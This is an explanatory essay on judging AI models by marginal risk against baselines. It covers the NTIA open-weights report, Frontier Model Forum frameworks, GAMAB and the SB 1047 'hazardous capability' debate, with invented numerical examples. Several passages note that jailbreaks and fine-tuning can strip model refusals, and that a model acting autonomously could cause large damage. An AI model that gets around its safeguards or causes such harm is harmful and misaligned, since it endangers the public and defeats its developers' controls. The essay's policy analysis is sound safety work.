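# Judging an AI model's hazard against what other models already make available

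## What it means to judge a model by what it adds

In AI policy, a model's marginal risk is the expected harm if the model exists minus the expected harm if it doesn't. Developers, researchers and governments use the idea to decide how much a new system matters when other systems can already do similar things.

Suppose a company is testing a new language model before release. A tester asks how to get past a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus, and the model gives a correct, usable answer. Another company's model, which anyone can download for free, answers the same question equally well. People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about whether the new model is hazardous. Some may say it is, because it can help somebody do something terrible, whether or not another model can too. Others may say it isn't, because anyone who wants the answer can already get it.

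In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI had tested it on troubleshooting and hands-on laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. But downloadable models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The best models on the test, open and closed, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. So although gpt-oss-120b's score looks alarming when compared with that estimate, it looks unremarkable among downloadable models.

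### Uplift, absolute risk and marginal risk

Uplift is how much using a model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task, or the speed or scale at which they can do it. It concerns one person and one task, while risk concerns everyone who might suffer the harm. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for regulating AI through "risk budgets", defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behavior over a stated period, which is the sum of each possible outcome's severity multiplied by its probability.

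Let S stand for the set of models that a would-be attacker can in fact obtain and use at a given date, with the safeguards those models have in practice. R(S) is then the total expected harm, over a year for instance, when the models in S are available. This total is the absolute risk. The marginal risk of a new model M is a difference between two such totals:

R(S with M) − R(S)

The situation without M is the baseline. It may or may not include other AI models, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* treats this choice as central to the subject.

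Suppose, for example, that ten people a year attempt a certain attack and that each success kills 1,000 people. Without an AI model, an attempt succeeds 1% of the time. Model A, which is free to download, raises the chance of success to 3%, and so would model B on its own. Attackers who have both can check one model's answers against the other's, which raises their chance of success to 3.1%.

| Models available (invented example) | Chance of success per attempt | Expected deaths per year, R(S) |
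|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 100 |
| A | 3% | 300 |
| B | 3% | 300 |
| A and B | 3.1% | 310 |

If A is already available, the marginal risk of B is 310 − 300, or 10 deaths a year. If A did not exist, the marginal risk of B would be 200. B is the same in both calculations, so a model's marginal risk depends on what else is available as well as on the model itself. It also depends on the order of release, since whichever model comes out first adds 200 deaths a year and the other adds 10.

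A model can add marginal risk without giving any attacker uplift. Suppose that B gives no attacker a better chance of success than A does, but is so much easier to run that twelve people make the attempt instead of ten. Expected deaths rise from 300 to 12 × 3% × 1,000, or 360, so B has a marginal risk of 60. Marginal risk can also be negative, if a model helps defenders more than attackers.

In the table, B adds 10 deaths, which sounds small when expressed as an increase of about 3% over the risk with A alone. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating such increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

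### Weights, safeguards and thresholds

What a model adds depends partly on how its developer releases it. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output. If the developer keeps them private, people can use the model only through a website or a programming interface, and the developer can watch for abuse and cut users off. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, stresses that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are public.

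Safeguards are measures that keep attackers from using a model's dangerous abilities or stealing its weights. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. With open weights, a user can remove the refusals by fine-tuning (training the model a little further on new examples) and can leave out the filters. Users also find wordings ("jailbreaks") that get around the refusals of closed models. Still, Tse and colleagues argue that the same capability is more likely to be misused unchecked in an open release, and that developers should therefore set more cautious limits before releasing a model openly. In the notation above, M has to mean the model together with its form of release, because weights that add little behind a well-defended interface may add a good deal as a free download.

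Developers mostly act on risk through capability thresholds, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines as levels of performance or capability that trigger specific mitigation measures. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called ASL-3. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic was still determining whether the model had definitely passed the threshold that requires those protections.

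A developer that calls its own model "hazardous" may have to delay the release, pay for stronger safeguards, or keep the weights private. Statutes that use the word, or one like it, attach legal duties to it. Failing to identify a hazardous model exposes the public to harm, while applying the label by mistake deprives people of a useful tool for little gain in safety.

### Why compare at all

One reason to judge a model by what it adds is that differences are easier to estimate than totals. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence for calculating their absolute probability. Williams and colleagues point out that a comparison can still be meaningful when the absolute probabilities are uncertain. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar difficulty in a more everyday setting, the replacement of an existing process with an AI system.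 The correct outcomes needed to score either one are often unknown or too expensive to collect, so the paper proposes assessing the difference without them.

In the invented example, R(S) is the number of attempts, times the chance of success, times the deaths per success. An experiment can measure uplift by giving one group of volunteers a model and another group only a search engine, setting both a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, and comparing the results. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes such human-uplift studies as a way to compare AI-assisted performance with performance without AI. To get from uplift to marginal risk, an analyst still has to estimate the number of attempts and the damage. This brings back much of the original uncertainty, because no experiment can reveal how many people will attempt an attack next year.

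In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the analyst first estimates the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and then estimates how much the models add. This method works well for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. It works less well for an AI system escaping human control, because there is no earlier rate of such events to start from. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* makes a similar distinction, treating marginal risk as usually the better measure where AI worsens an existing risk rather than creating a new one.

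The other argument for comparing is that it shows what a restriction would achieve. Suppose a regulator in the example sees 310 expected deaths a year and forbids B. The figure falls to 300, and everyone who would have used B for ordinary work loses it. Forbidding A as well would in theory do far more good, but A is an open-weight model and people already have copies. A regulator who looked only at what B can do would have expected a much larger benefit from the ban. However, 300 expected deaths a year remain, and a rule that considers only what each model adds gives nobody a reason to reduce them.

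### The framework of 2024

The idea entered AI policy through the dispute over open-weight models. In December 2023 a group of researchers, most of them at Stanford, published a policy brief that, in the summary given by *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), asked people to think about the marginal risk of open models relative to closed models or to pre-existing technologies. Two months later many of the same researchers, with others, turned the request into a procedure. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked for six things from anyone who claims that open models make a given kind of misuse worse:

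1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, how an attacker would carry it out, and what resources the attacker has.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defenses that exist without them, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, allowing for that existing risk and those defenses.
5. Assess how easily new defenses could deal with whatever risk remains.
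6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The descriptions of existing risk and existing defenses together give an estimate of R(S), and the evidence of marginal risk gives an estimate of the difference. The assessment of new defenses covers how people respond to a new threat, which the formula leaves out. Because of that response, a difference measured on the day of release may shrink later.

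Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies against the list, one for each kind of misuse commonly attributed to open models. They judged six of the seven incomplete, and found no evidence of marginal risk in four. A 2023 study of pandemic pathogens, for instance, clearly described a threat, that untrained people could obtain and make a virus, but did not compare the model's help with what the same people could find on the internet. A study of disinformation showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the cost of distributing it and maintaining fake accounts, which Kapoor and colleagues thought was likely to be the larger expense. Only a study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material covered every step. It measured how common such images already were, reviewed the legal and technical defenses, and traced most of the material to one family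 of open image models.

As Kapoor and colleagues say, an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but it is insufficient by itself to show an increase in risk. It also does not show that the risk is small. Whether missing evidence should count for or against release depends on who bears the burden of proof, which the six steps do not settle. The evidence has also been slow to arrive. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes it as unclear how much counterfactual risk open-weight models will pose compared with closed ones.

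Kapoor and colleagues reached different conclusions in two cases they analyzed. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for the automated search for software vulnerabilities. Attackers had long had free tools for this, and defenders could use the new models too. Closed models offered limited protection, because a request to find a bug in a piece of code looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or from the programmer who wrote the code. Kapoor and colleagues were judging the models of early 2024, and they explicitly assumed that improving capabilities would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defense. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Image editing software had existed for decades, but users could adapt open models to depict a specific person, non-experts could then run the adapted models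 on a laptop or a phone, and there were few promising defenses.

The paper acknowledges that its framework has no way to weigh the marginal risk of a release against its benefits, so the framework alone is not enough to decide whether to release a model. The paper also acknowledges that the framework covers only the dangers somebody has thought of.

### Uptake by the US government

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Department of Commerce to report on powerful models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. It bases its whole analysis on marginal risk and counts a risk only if it meets three conditions. The risk must be greater for open models than for closed ones. It must also be greater than the risk from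 search engines, other non-AI technology and smaller AI models. Finally, future open models must add to the risk from those already released, since a restriction can do little about weights that people have already downloaded.

NTIA justified the comparison as a matter of fairness, because without it a government might restrict open models more tightly than alternatives with a similar balance of benefits and risks. It added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. It also noted that most research examines models that are already public, so proof that a model's weights should have stayed private might emerge only after the release, too late to act on.

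NTIA concluded that the evidence at the time was not enough to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions in the future. It advised the government not to restrict them for the moment, but to collect and evaluate evidence and keep the ability to step in. Possible measures ranged from staged release to outright prohibition.

Since then, the comparison has spread from open models to frontier models in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it as one approach to evaluating open releases, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that many organizations now rely on it, though they use different baselines.

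## Which baseline to compare with

Williams and colleagues list four things a developer might compare a new model with: human performance, the world at an earlier date, the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model. The second and fourth are too broad for exact work. The world at an earlier date differs from a world without AI, and competitors' models differ in who can get them and how well their safeguards hold. Dividing these two categories gives seven baselines in total.

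| Baseline | What it contains | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Everything people can use today except AI, such as search engines, textbooks and hired help | What would this model add if there were no others? |
| Technology of a fixed past date | Everything available on that date, and nothing newer | How much has changed since then? |
| Unaided human experts | Specialists' performance on the same test, without AI | Could the model stand in for a specialist? |
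| The developer's previous model | The last version that the developer released | What does this update change? |
| Best open-weight model | The downloadable model that would help an attacker most | What would attackers gain beyond what nobody can take back? |
| Best model of any kind | The available model, open or closed, that would help an attacker most, with its safeguards as they work in practice | What would attackers gain beyond what they can get today? |
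| Closed frontier | The abilities of the most capable closed models, whatever their safeguards | How close is the model to the limit of what AI can do? |

### What each baseline leaves out

No-AI and fixed-date baselines are easy to confuse, but the difference between them grows over time. Suppose a company started selling a laboratory kit in 2025 that makes viruses easier to grow. A no-AI baseline for 2026 would include the kit, because it leaves out only AI. A baseline fixed at early 2023 would not, so comparing a model with it would count the kit's effect as well as the model's. The early-2023 baseline would include some AI, however, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A fixed date has the practical advantage that nobody can move it, whereas a no-AI baseline gets harder to reproduce each year as search engines and other ordinary products add AI.

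Even "no AI" needs an exact definition. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* excludes large language models from its baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) excludes any significant use of AI, in nine scenarios that range from phishing to espionage. It estimates how much the risk rises if every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI. This is the marginal risk of AI as a whole, which is useful to a government planning its defenses but does not measure the effect of a developer releasing one more model.

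The comparison with human experts sets the model's performance beside a person's, instead of comparing two situations that an attacker could be in. This comparison made gpt-oss-120b's score look alarming. It matters most where an attacker's main obstacle is finding a specialist who will help. But a model that matches experts on written questions may still give advice that a novice can't carry out in the lab, and someone who knows nothing may still get a great deal of help from a model that falls well short of experts. The result also depends on which experts took the test.

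A developer's own previous model is the easiest baseline, because the developer has full access to both versions and can run the same tests on each. Williams and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's 2024 evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an example. If somebody has examined the previous model and judged it acceptable, it can serve as a reference model, and a new version with no greater dangerous abilities can reasonably be judged acceptable too. Without that earlier judgement, being no worse than the last version is little evidence that the new one is acceptable. Small increases in dangerous abilities can also add up to a large increase over many versions.

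The three baselines made of other developers' models differ in what an attacker can count on. An attacker who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep it. The best model of any kind may be closed, and its developer can repair its safeguards or withdraw it, so this baseline can fall as well as rise. "Best" here means most helpful to an attacker, so a mediocre model without safeguards can rank above a stronger one with good safeguards. The closed frontier measures only ability, so it includes help that attackers cannot get. A new model that matches it can still add a great deal of risk if the new model is free to download and the frontier models have working safeguards.

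### One model against four baselines

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a new model called Heron. It gives volunteers with some training in biology a harmless stand-in for one step in making a dangerous virus, and 30% of those using Heron succeed. The developer has a rule for what to do next:

- If Heron's success rate is 15 or more percentage points above the baseline, keep the weights private.
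- If it is at least 5 but less than 15 points above, release the weights to approved users first.
- If it is within 5 points of the baseline, release the weights openly but keep testing for this danger.
- If it is 5 or more points below, release the weights openly and stop testing for this danger.

| Baseline (invented example) | Success rate | Heron's difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI: volunteers use a search engine | 10% | +20 points | Keep the weights private |
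| Best open-weight model | 22% | +8 points | Approved users first |
| Best model of any kind: a closed model with safeguards that users can get around | 29% | +1 point | Release openly, keep testing |
| Closed frontier: the strongest closed model, tested with its safeguards off | 45% | −15 points | Release openly, stop testing |

Heron, the test and the rule are the same in every row, so the four verdicts differ only because the baselines do. Some baselines are better guides to the decision than others. The 45% comes from a test with the safeguards off, and attackers cannot switch them off. Attackers can reach 29% today, but the closed model's developer may fix the weakness next month. They would then have 22% if Heron's weights were still private, or 30% if they were public. Because nobody can undo an open release, the best open-weight model is the safest of the three AI baselines to use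 here, and it supports releasing to approved users first.

The comparison with no AI is still informative. If attackers use the most helpful downloadable model, the 20-point difference divides into 12 points that existing open-weight models already add and 8 that Heron would add. A developer who reported only the 8 would leave out that AI had already more than doubled the success rate.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

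Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline is a situation without modern AI systems, for example with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. No AI and a fixed date of early 2023 are both pre-AI baselines. The best model of any kind is the full post-AI baseline, and the best open-weight model is a narrower version that excludes closed models. Human experts and the developer's previous model fit neither type well.

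In the earlier example of models A and B, B's marginal risk is 200 deaths a year against a pre-AI baseline and 10 against a post-AI baseline that includes A. The difference of 190 is the harm that B would make possible but A already does.

Alaga and Chen reviewed the safety policies of frontier AI developers and found that they do not consistently specify which type of baseline they use. This is a serious gap because a developer with model B could report a marginal risk of 10 while another developer with an equally dangerous model reported 200, and readers could not tell that the two had used different baselines. Readers also could not tell whether a year-to-year fall in one developer's figures came from safer models or from a change of baseline.

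The paper also warns that a shift toward post-AI baselines could let each model look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. It recommends that developers say whether their baseline is pre-AI or post-AI, be more transparent about the factors that determine risk, and be prepared to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Naming the baseline takes little effort, but reducing the aggregate risk is much harder because most of it may come from models that other companies have released.

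### A fixed standard or a moving one

A "frontier AI framework" is a company's policy on how to handle the most extreme risks from its models. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, uses a baseline to decide which risks a framework should cover and how much of a covered risk is acceptable. When the Forum published the report in June 2025, its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and each had a framework.

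The report considers frameworks especially valuable for risks with four features: the harm could be severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to it, it could be immediate or irreversible, and the model poses "heightened marginal risk", meaning it is "not merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". A model would meet this last condition if it let low-skilled people build chemical weapons that only well-resourced states could build before, or if it created an entirely new category of risk.

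The report's example of an existing tool is a search engine, which suggests a pre-AI baseline. But the condition has no cut-off date, and every model becomes an existing tool once it is on the market. If older models count, a danger that several of them already pose no longer meets the condition, and a developer could drop it from the framework just as more people became able to cause the harm. The condition is a sensible way to set priorities if it means "more than people could do before AI".

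The Frontier Model Forum describes two approaches to deciding how much risk to accept. Under a static historical standard, a developer sets its thresholds at one point in time, such as 2023, and never adjusts them. This is clear and consistent, but it could put a careful developer at a disadvantage against less careful rivals, and it ignores changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI. Under a marginal risk assessment, a developer considers what its model adds to what is already possible. This keeps the baseline current but allows "risk creep", in which several small increases, each below the limit for a single model, add up to a large one. An irresponsible developer could also raise the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model.

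This contrast combines two choices that a developer could make separately: what to compare the model with, and what to do about the result. Any disadvantage to the developer comes from the safeguards it then has to apply, not from the comparison with 2023 technology itself. A developer could therefore always report its results against 2023 technology and still consider rivals when choosing safeguards. According to the report, Anthropic's policy in June 2025 worked roughly this way. It used a fixed 2023 baseline for the initial assessment but allowed Anthropic to reconsider the required safeguards if a rival went without them. Among the other members, Microsoft included available open-weight models in its baseline, Meta included other frontier models, and Amazon referred to existing tools without making clear whether they included AI.

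The Frontier Model Forum leaves open which baseline to use and calls for common practices. It suggests, as one option, that developers commit to standards at least as strict as those of the current ecosystem and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. Sharing this information would help under any baseline, but the commitment would permit weak safeguards if those were normal in the ecosystem.

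### Distance from the closed frontier

Tse and colleagues use the closed frontier to decide how closely to examine an open-weight model before release. Their proposal has three levels:

| Model's capability | Recommended scrutiny |
|---|---|
| Above the best closed models | The most intensive evaluation before release, an audit by a third party, and continuous monitoring afterwards |
| Level with them | Standardized evaluation and shared safety guidance |
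| Well below them | Simplified evaluation, with self-governance by the community and industry |

The reasoning is that a model that goes beyond every existing one may bring dangers that nobody has dealt with. The proposal also directs limited resources to the few releases most likely to need them, and spares small developers the expense of a full audit. To assess capability, Tse and colleagues want developers to test what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the released model by fine-tuning it.

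A model's position relative to the frontier is a weaker guide to its danger than the three levels imply. An open-weight model at the middle level is as capable as the best closed models, but its users can remove its safeguards. Releasing it could therefore give attackers help they had no practical way to get before. The framework elsewhere calls for more cautious limits on open releases for this reason, so it is odd that a model equal to the closed frontier should get less scrutiny than one slightly above it.

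The lowest level has a different problem. If the closed frontier is far past the point at which models become dangerous, an open-weight model can be well behind it and still be dangerous. Heron, at 30% against the frontier's 45%, might qualify for a simplified evaluation even though it triples the success rate of people with only a search engine. It might qualify even if it were the most helpful model anyone could download.

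The framework protects against this with "red lines", which are outcomes defined as unacceptable in areas such as biological and cyber threats. It requires suspending the release of any model that crosses one, regardless of how the model compares with the frontier. A developer therefore uses the comparison with closed models to decide how thoroughly to evaluate a model, and the red lines to decide how to respond to the results. But a simplified evaluation is more likely than a full one to miss that a model has crossed a line. The scheme would be safer if only models well below both the frontier and the red lines qualified for simplified evaluation.

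Tse and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison on the day of release does not establish how much harm may follow. They cite DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025. If users can jailbreak such a model, its stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical. They therefore want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. They also recommend periodically reviewing whether the cumulative trend in capabilities calls for a different threshold.

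### The comparison with transport safety

Other industries have long used relative standards. The best-known example in this debate is GAMAB, short for the French *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"). This principle of European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes it as similar to the use of marginal risk in AI.

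The principle carries over well where an AI system replaces an existing process. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses the example of evaluating tenders, which are companies' bids for a contract. It compares pairs of human evaluators with pairs of one human and one AI system. On 200 synthetic cases, the rate of inconsistent decisions was 0.2% lower with the AI system, and the paper concludes that the new process is no worse than the old one and slightly better. Because the difference is so small, the evidence that the new process is no worse is stronger than the evidence that it is better. Consistency is also only an indirect measure of quality, because two evaluators can agree and both be wrong.

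A comparison with a competitor's AI model differs from GAMAB in three ways. The most important is that regulators and passengers already accept the reference railway as safe, whereas a competitor's model may have no endorsement beyond its developer's decision to release it. Acceptance doesn't prove safety, and Chen and colleagues point out that people deem some long-standing systems safe by convention, without the data to check. Still, years of operation give the public a chance to notice accidents and object, and a model released last month hasn't been in use long enough for that.

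The two standards also change in opposite directions. "State of the art" refers to good practice, so under GAMAB each improvement in safety raises the standard for the next system. A post-AI baseline consists of the most risk-enabling models available, so each more dangerous release lowers the standard. They differ because attackers look for the most helpful model, while passengers do not look for the most dangerous train. A fair estimate of what a new model adds to attackers' abilities therefore has to include the most helpful existing one. This makes the post-AI baseline a reasonable way to predict the effect of a release, but it does not make the existing level of danger acceptable, whereas GAMAB assumes that its reference system's level is acceptable.

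Finally, a new signaling system usually replaces the old one, while a new AI model is added to those already in use. Replacing a signaling system with an equally safe one leaves the total risk unchanged, but adding an AI model as dangerous as an existing one can increase it, as B did in the earlier example.

Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The nearest precedent they offer is in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working on a virus that many already study may add relatively little risk, though such laboratories are strictly regulated. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* also uses a biosecurity example, but to attack marginal-risk reasoning. It imagines a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance every month of causing a pandemic.

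Mature industries also set absolute limits on risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the US aviation industry limits failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to a probability of one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. An aircraft has to meet the aviation limit however dangerous its competitors are. Frontier AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds instead, and a developer that defines those thresholds relative to other companies' models has no fixed limit.

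## California's SB 1047 and the safe models its comparison could catch

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have made a comparison between AI models part of state law. It placed safety duties on the developers of very large models, and most of those duties applied unless a developer could rule out that its model had a "hazardous capability". Whether a capability was hazardous depended on how much harder a disaster would be to cause without such models. Even supporters of the bill worried that this baseline could make a harmless model count as hazardous. The Legislature changed the wording several times before passing the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

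### The definition, phrase by phrase

The comparison was in the bill by March, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis prepared for a hearing. The version of April 16, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), kept it. Under that text a hazardous capability was the capability of a covered model "to be used to enable" any of four kinds of harm, provided that the harm was "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The four harms were:

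- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties as the result;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage, in one incident or several related ones;
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously, through conduct that would break California's criminal law if a human did it;
- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity.

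The text put no number on "mass casualties".

A "covered model" was one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or individual steps of arithmetic. A model trained with fewer operations also counted if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10^26-operation model of 2024. In its June 2024 analysis, *SB 1047*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the threshold, so the bill concerned models that did not yet exist.

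The words "to be used to enable" refer to what a model could do, so a developer had to consider the danger before anybody misused the model. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out. A developer could not rely on a model's refusals if users could train them away.

"Significantly more difficult" describes uplift as the extra difficulty an attacker would face without the model's help. The April text did not specify how much extra difficulty was significant, or whether to measure it in money, time, skill or the chance of success.

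The last phrase sets the baseline. The word "a" in it means the comparison was with a world in which attackers had no access to any covered model, not just the model being judged.

### A world without covered models

The bill's baseline consists of the no-AI baseline plus every AI model too small or too weak for the bill to cover, so it differs slightly from each of the seven described earlier. In April 2024, the bill probably covered no existing model, so the first covered model would have been compared with everything an attacker could already use.

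The gap would have opened with the second covered model, because the baseline would not have included the first. The baseline also would not have risen much as developers learned to get more from less computing power. A smaller model that matched the performance of a 10^26-operation model of 2024 would also have become a covered model, which would have excluded it from the baseline. The AI in the baseline would have stayed below roughly that level, while other technology in it kept improving.

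There was a good reason to leave all covered models out of the baseline together. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who supported the bill, illustrated it with two invented companies, Acme and Zenith, whose models are equally good at helping with attacks on critical infrastructure. Criminals use one of the models to cause enormous damage. If the baseline left out only the model being judged, Acme could argue that the criminals would otherwise have used Zenith's model, and Zenith could argue the same about Acme's. Neither model would count as making the attack significantly easier, although the attack would have been much harder if neither had been available. Leaving both models out of the baseline prevents the companies from using this excuse.

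Mowshowitz read the clause as requiring more than proof that criminals had used a covered model somewhere in their scheme, but not proof that they had needed one particular model.

### Mowshowitz's two objections

Mowshowitz nevertheless thought that the comparison could catch safe models in two ways.

One way the comparison could catch a safe model is through general productivity. If covered models become ordinary office tools for email, scheduling, hiring and payroll, they make almost every project easier, including criminal ones. Suppose a model handles a company's payroll taxes so well that the company can afford another employee, and this employee builds a nuclear weapon. The weapon might have been significantly harder to build without a covered model, but Mowshowitz did not think anyone should blame the model for that. The April text had no words that separated such help from help with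 the harm itself, a problem that extends beyond SB 1047.

The comparison could also catch a safe model through substitution. Suppose a criminal uses a new model for routine work that an older covered model, which everybody considers safe, would have done just as well. The new model has made no difference, but the baseline excludes the older model too, so the comparison attributes to the new one all the help that any covered model could have given.

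Charles Foster, another critic of the wording, described a related case in which someone combines one developer's safe model with another developer's unsafe one. The combination is dangerous, and the harm would be much harder to cause without covered models, so the safe model's developer might be held responsible.

Mowshowitz proposed putting safe models back into the baseline, so that a model would be compared with how difficult the harm would be for someone who had access to covered models known to be safe, but not to other covered models. He argued that if Acme's and Zenith's models could do the same things with similar difficulty, either both would have a hazardous capability or neither would. A developer could no longer escape responsibility by pointing to an equally dangerous rival model, and it would not be responsible merely because a criminal had chosen its model over an equally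 safe one.

### The proposal in numbers

Suppose a group wants to shut down a power grid and cause more than $500 million in damage. Suppose also that a court would consider the harm "significantly more difficult" to cause without a model if the model at least doubles the group's chance of success. There are three covered models. Ledger helps with office work and ordinary programming, and everybody considers it safe. Docket comes from another company and is equal to Ledger in every respect. Breaker can find weaknesses in the systems that control power grids.

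| Covered model used (invented example) | Chance of success | April text: compared with no covered model | Mowshowitz's proposal: compared with Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | | |
| Ledger | 4% | 2 times: hazardous | Already known to be safe |
| Docket | 4% | 2 times: hazardous | No difference: not hazardous |
| Breaker | 12% | 6 times: hazardous | 3 times: hazardous |

Under the April text, all three models are hazardous, so the label does not distinguish an office assistant from a tool for attacking power grids. Under Mowshowitz's proposal, only Breaker is hazardous. If a rival released a copy of Breaker, the copy would also be hazardous, because Breaker is not a safe model and so would not be in the baseline.

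The last column depends on Ledger being known to be safe, but the proposal does not explain how anyone would establish that. If no covered model has yet passed, the baseline for Ledger is the original 2%. Ledger doubles that figure, so it fails. Docket then has no safe model to be compared with, so it fails too.

Judging the two models at the same time does not help. If both count as safe, each belongs in the other's baseline, and neither improves on 4%, so both are safe under the definition. If both count as hazardous, neither belongs in the baseline, and each doubles 2%, so both are hazardous. The proposal guarantees that Ledger and Docket get the same verdict, as Mowshowitz wanted, but it is consistent with either verdict.

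The first safe model therefore has to enter the baseline by some route other than the comparison. Mowshowitz suggested a separate clause that would allow this, under which a general gain in productivity would not be a hazardous capability. If Ledger raises the group's chances only by handling its email and scheduling, a court would disregard the increase, and Ledger could enter the baseline. Mowshowitz offered the clause mostly to reassure people, but in this example his main proposal cannot clear any model without it.

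The proposal also depends on the first judgement being right. Suppose testers miss Breaker's knowledge of power grids and wrongly declare it safe. The baseline then rises to 12%. A later model that gives the group a 20% chance of success does not double that, so it does not count as hazardous either, although it makes success ten times as likely as it was without covered models. After one such mistake, every later model that was at most moderately more dangerous than Breaker would also pass.

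Foster instead preferred a rule requiring each developer to ensure that training or releasing its own model did not make hazardous capabilities significantly easier to acquire. The baseline for this rule is the actual world without that one model. The rule clears Docket without anyone having to certify Ledger first, and it deals with combinations of models directly. But if Breaker is already on the market, the rule also clears a copy of Breaker, which is the excuse that Acme and Zenith used.

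How much these objections matter depends on how helpful covered models would have been. In *Thoughts on SB 1047* (2024), an essay that broadly supports the bill, Ryan Greenblatt considers Mowshowitz's change a reasonable but relatively unimportant improvement, because models just over the threshold would not be very capable. If Ledger raised the group's chance from 2% to only 2.1%, it would pass under the April text. The objections matter more for later models, which would be further above the threshold and more heavily used in ordinary work.

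### Would a court have read the clause so broadly?

Supporters answered these examples by saying that no sensible official would apply the clause this way. Mowshowitz himself expected a flexible regulator and realistic courts to deal with both of his objections. He still wanted clearer wording because it had little downside and would calm the bill's critics.

The bill's structure partly supported this answer. Only the state's Attorney General could sue under the bill. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, remedies such as damages or a court-ordered shutdown were available only after harm had occurred or when there was an imminent risk or threat to public safety. A lawsuit over a payroll assistant would therefore have required a catastrophe, or an imminent risk of one, and an Attorney General willing to argue that the assistant had enabled it.

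The bill's list of harms also limited which damage could count. Quintin Pope, a critic of the bill, worried about ordinary online crime, which the FBI said had cost about $12.5 billion in 2023. He reasoned that if 5% of criminals used the best open model of the day, that model would play a part in more than $500 million of damage every year ($625 million, on his figures). The bill might then ban the model, even if the criminals would have done as much damage without it. Mowshowitz replied that the cyberattack clause covered only critical infrastructure and that the clause on criminal conduct covered only autonomous models. The final category, threats of "comparable severity", could not cover any $500 million of damage whatever its kind, because that would make the two narrower clauses pointless.

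This reading of the list is persuasive, and it answers Pope's example as he gave it. But it is a weaker defense of the comparison. If the criminals did attack critical infrastructure, and would have done the same damage with another covered model, the April baseline would still have excluded that other model from the comparison.

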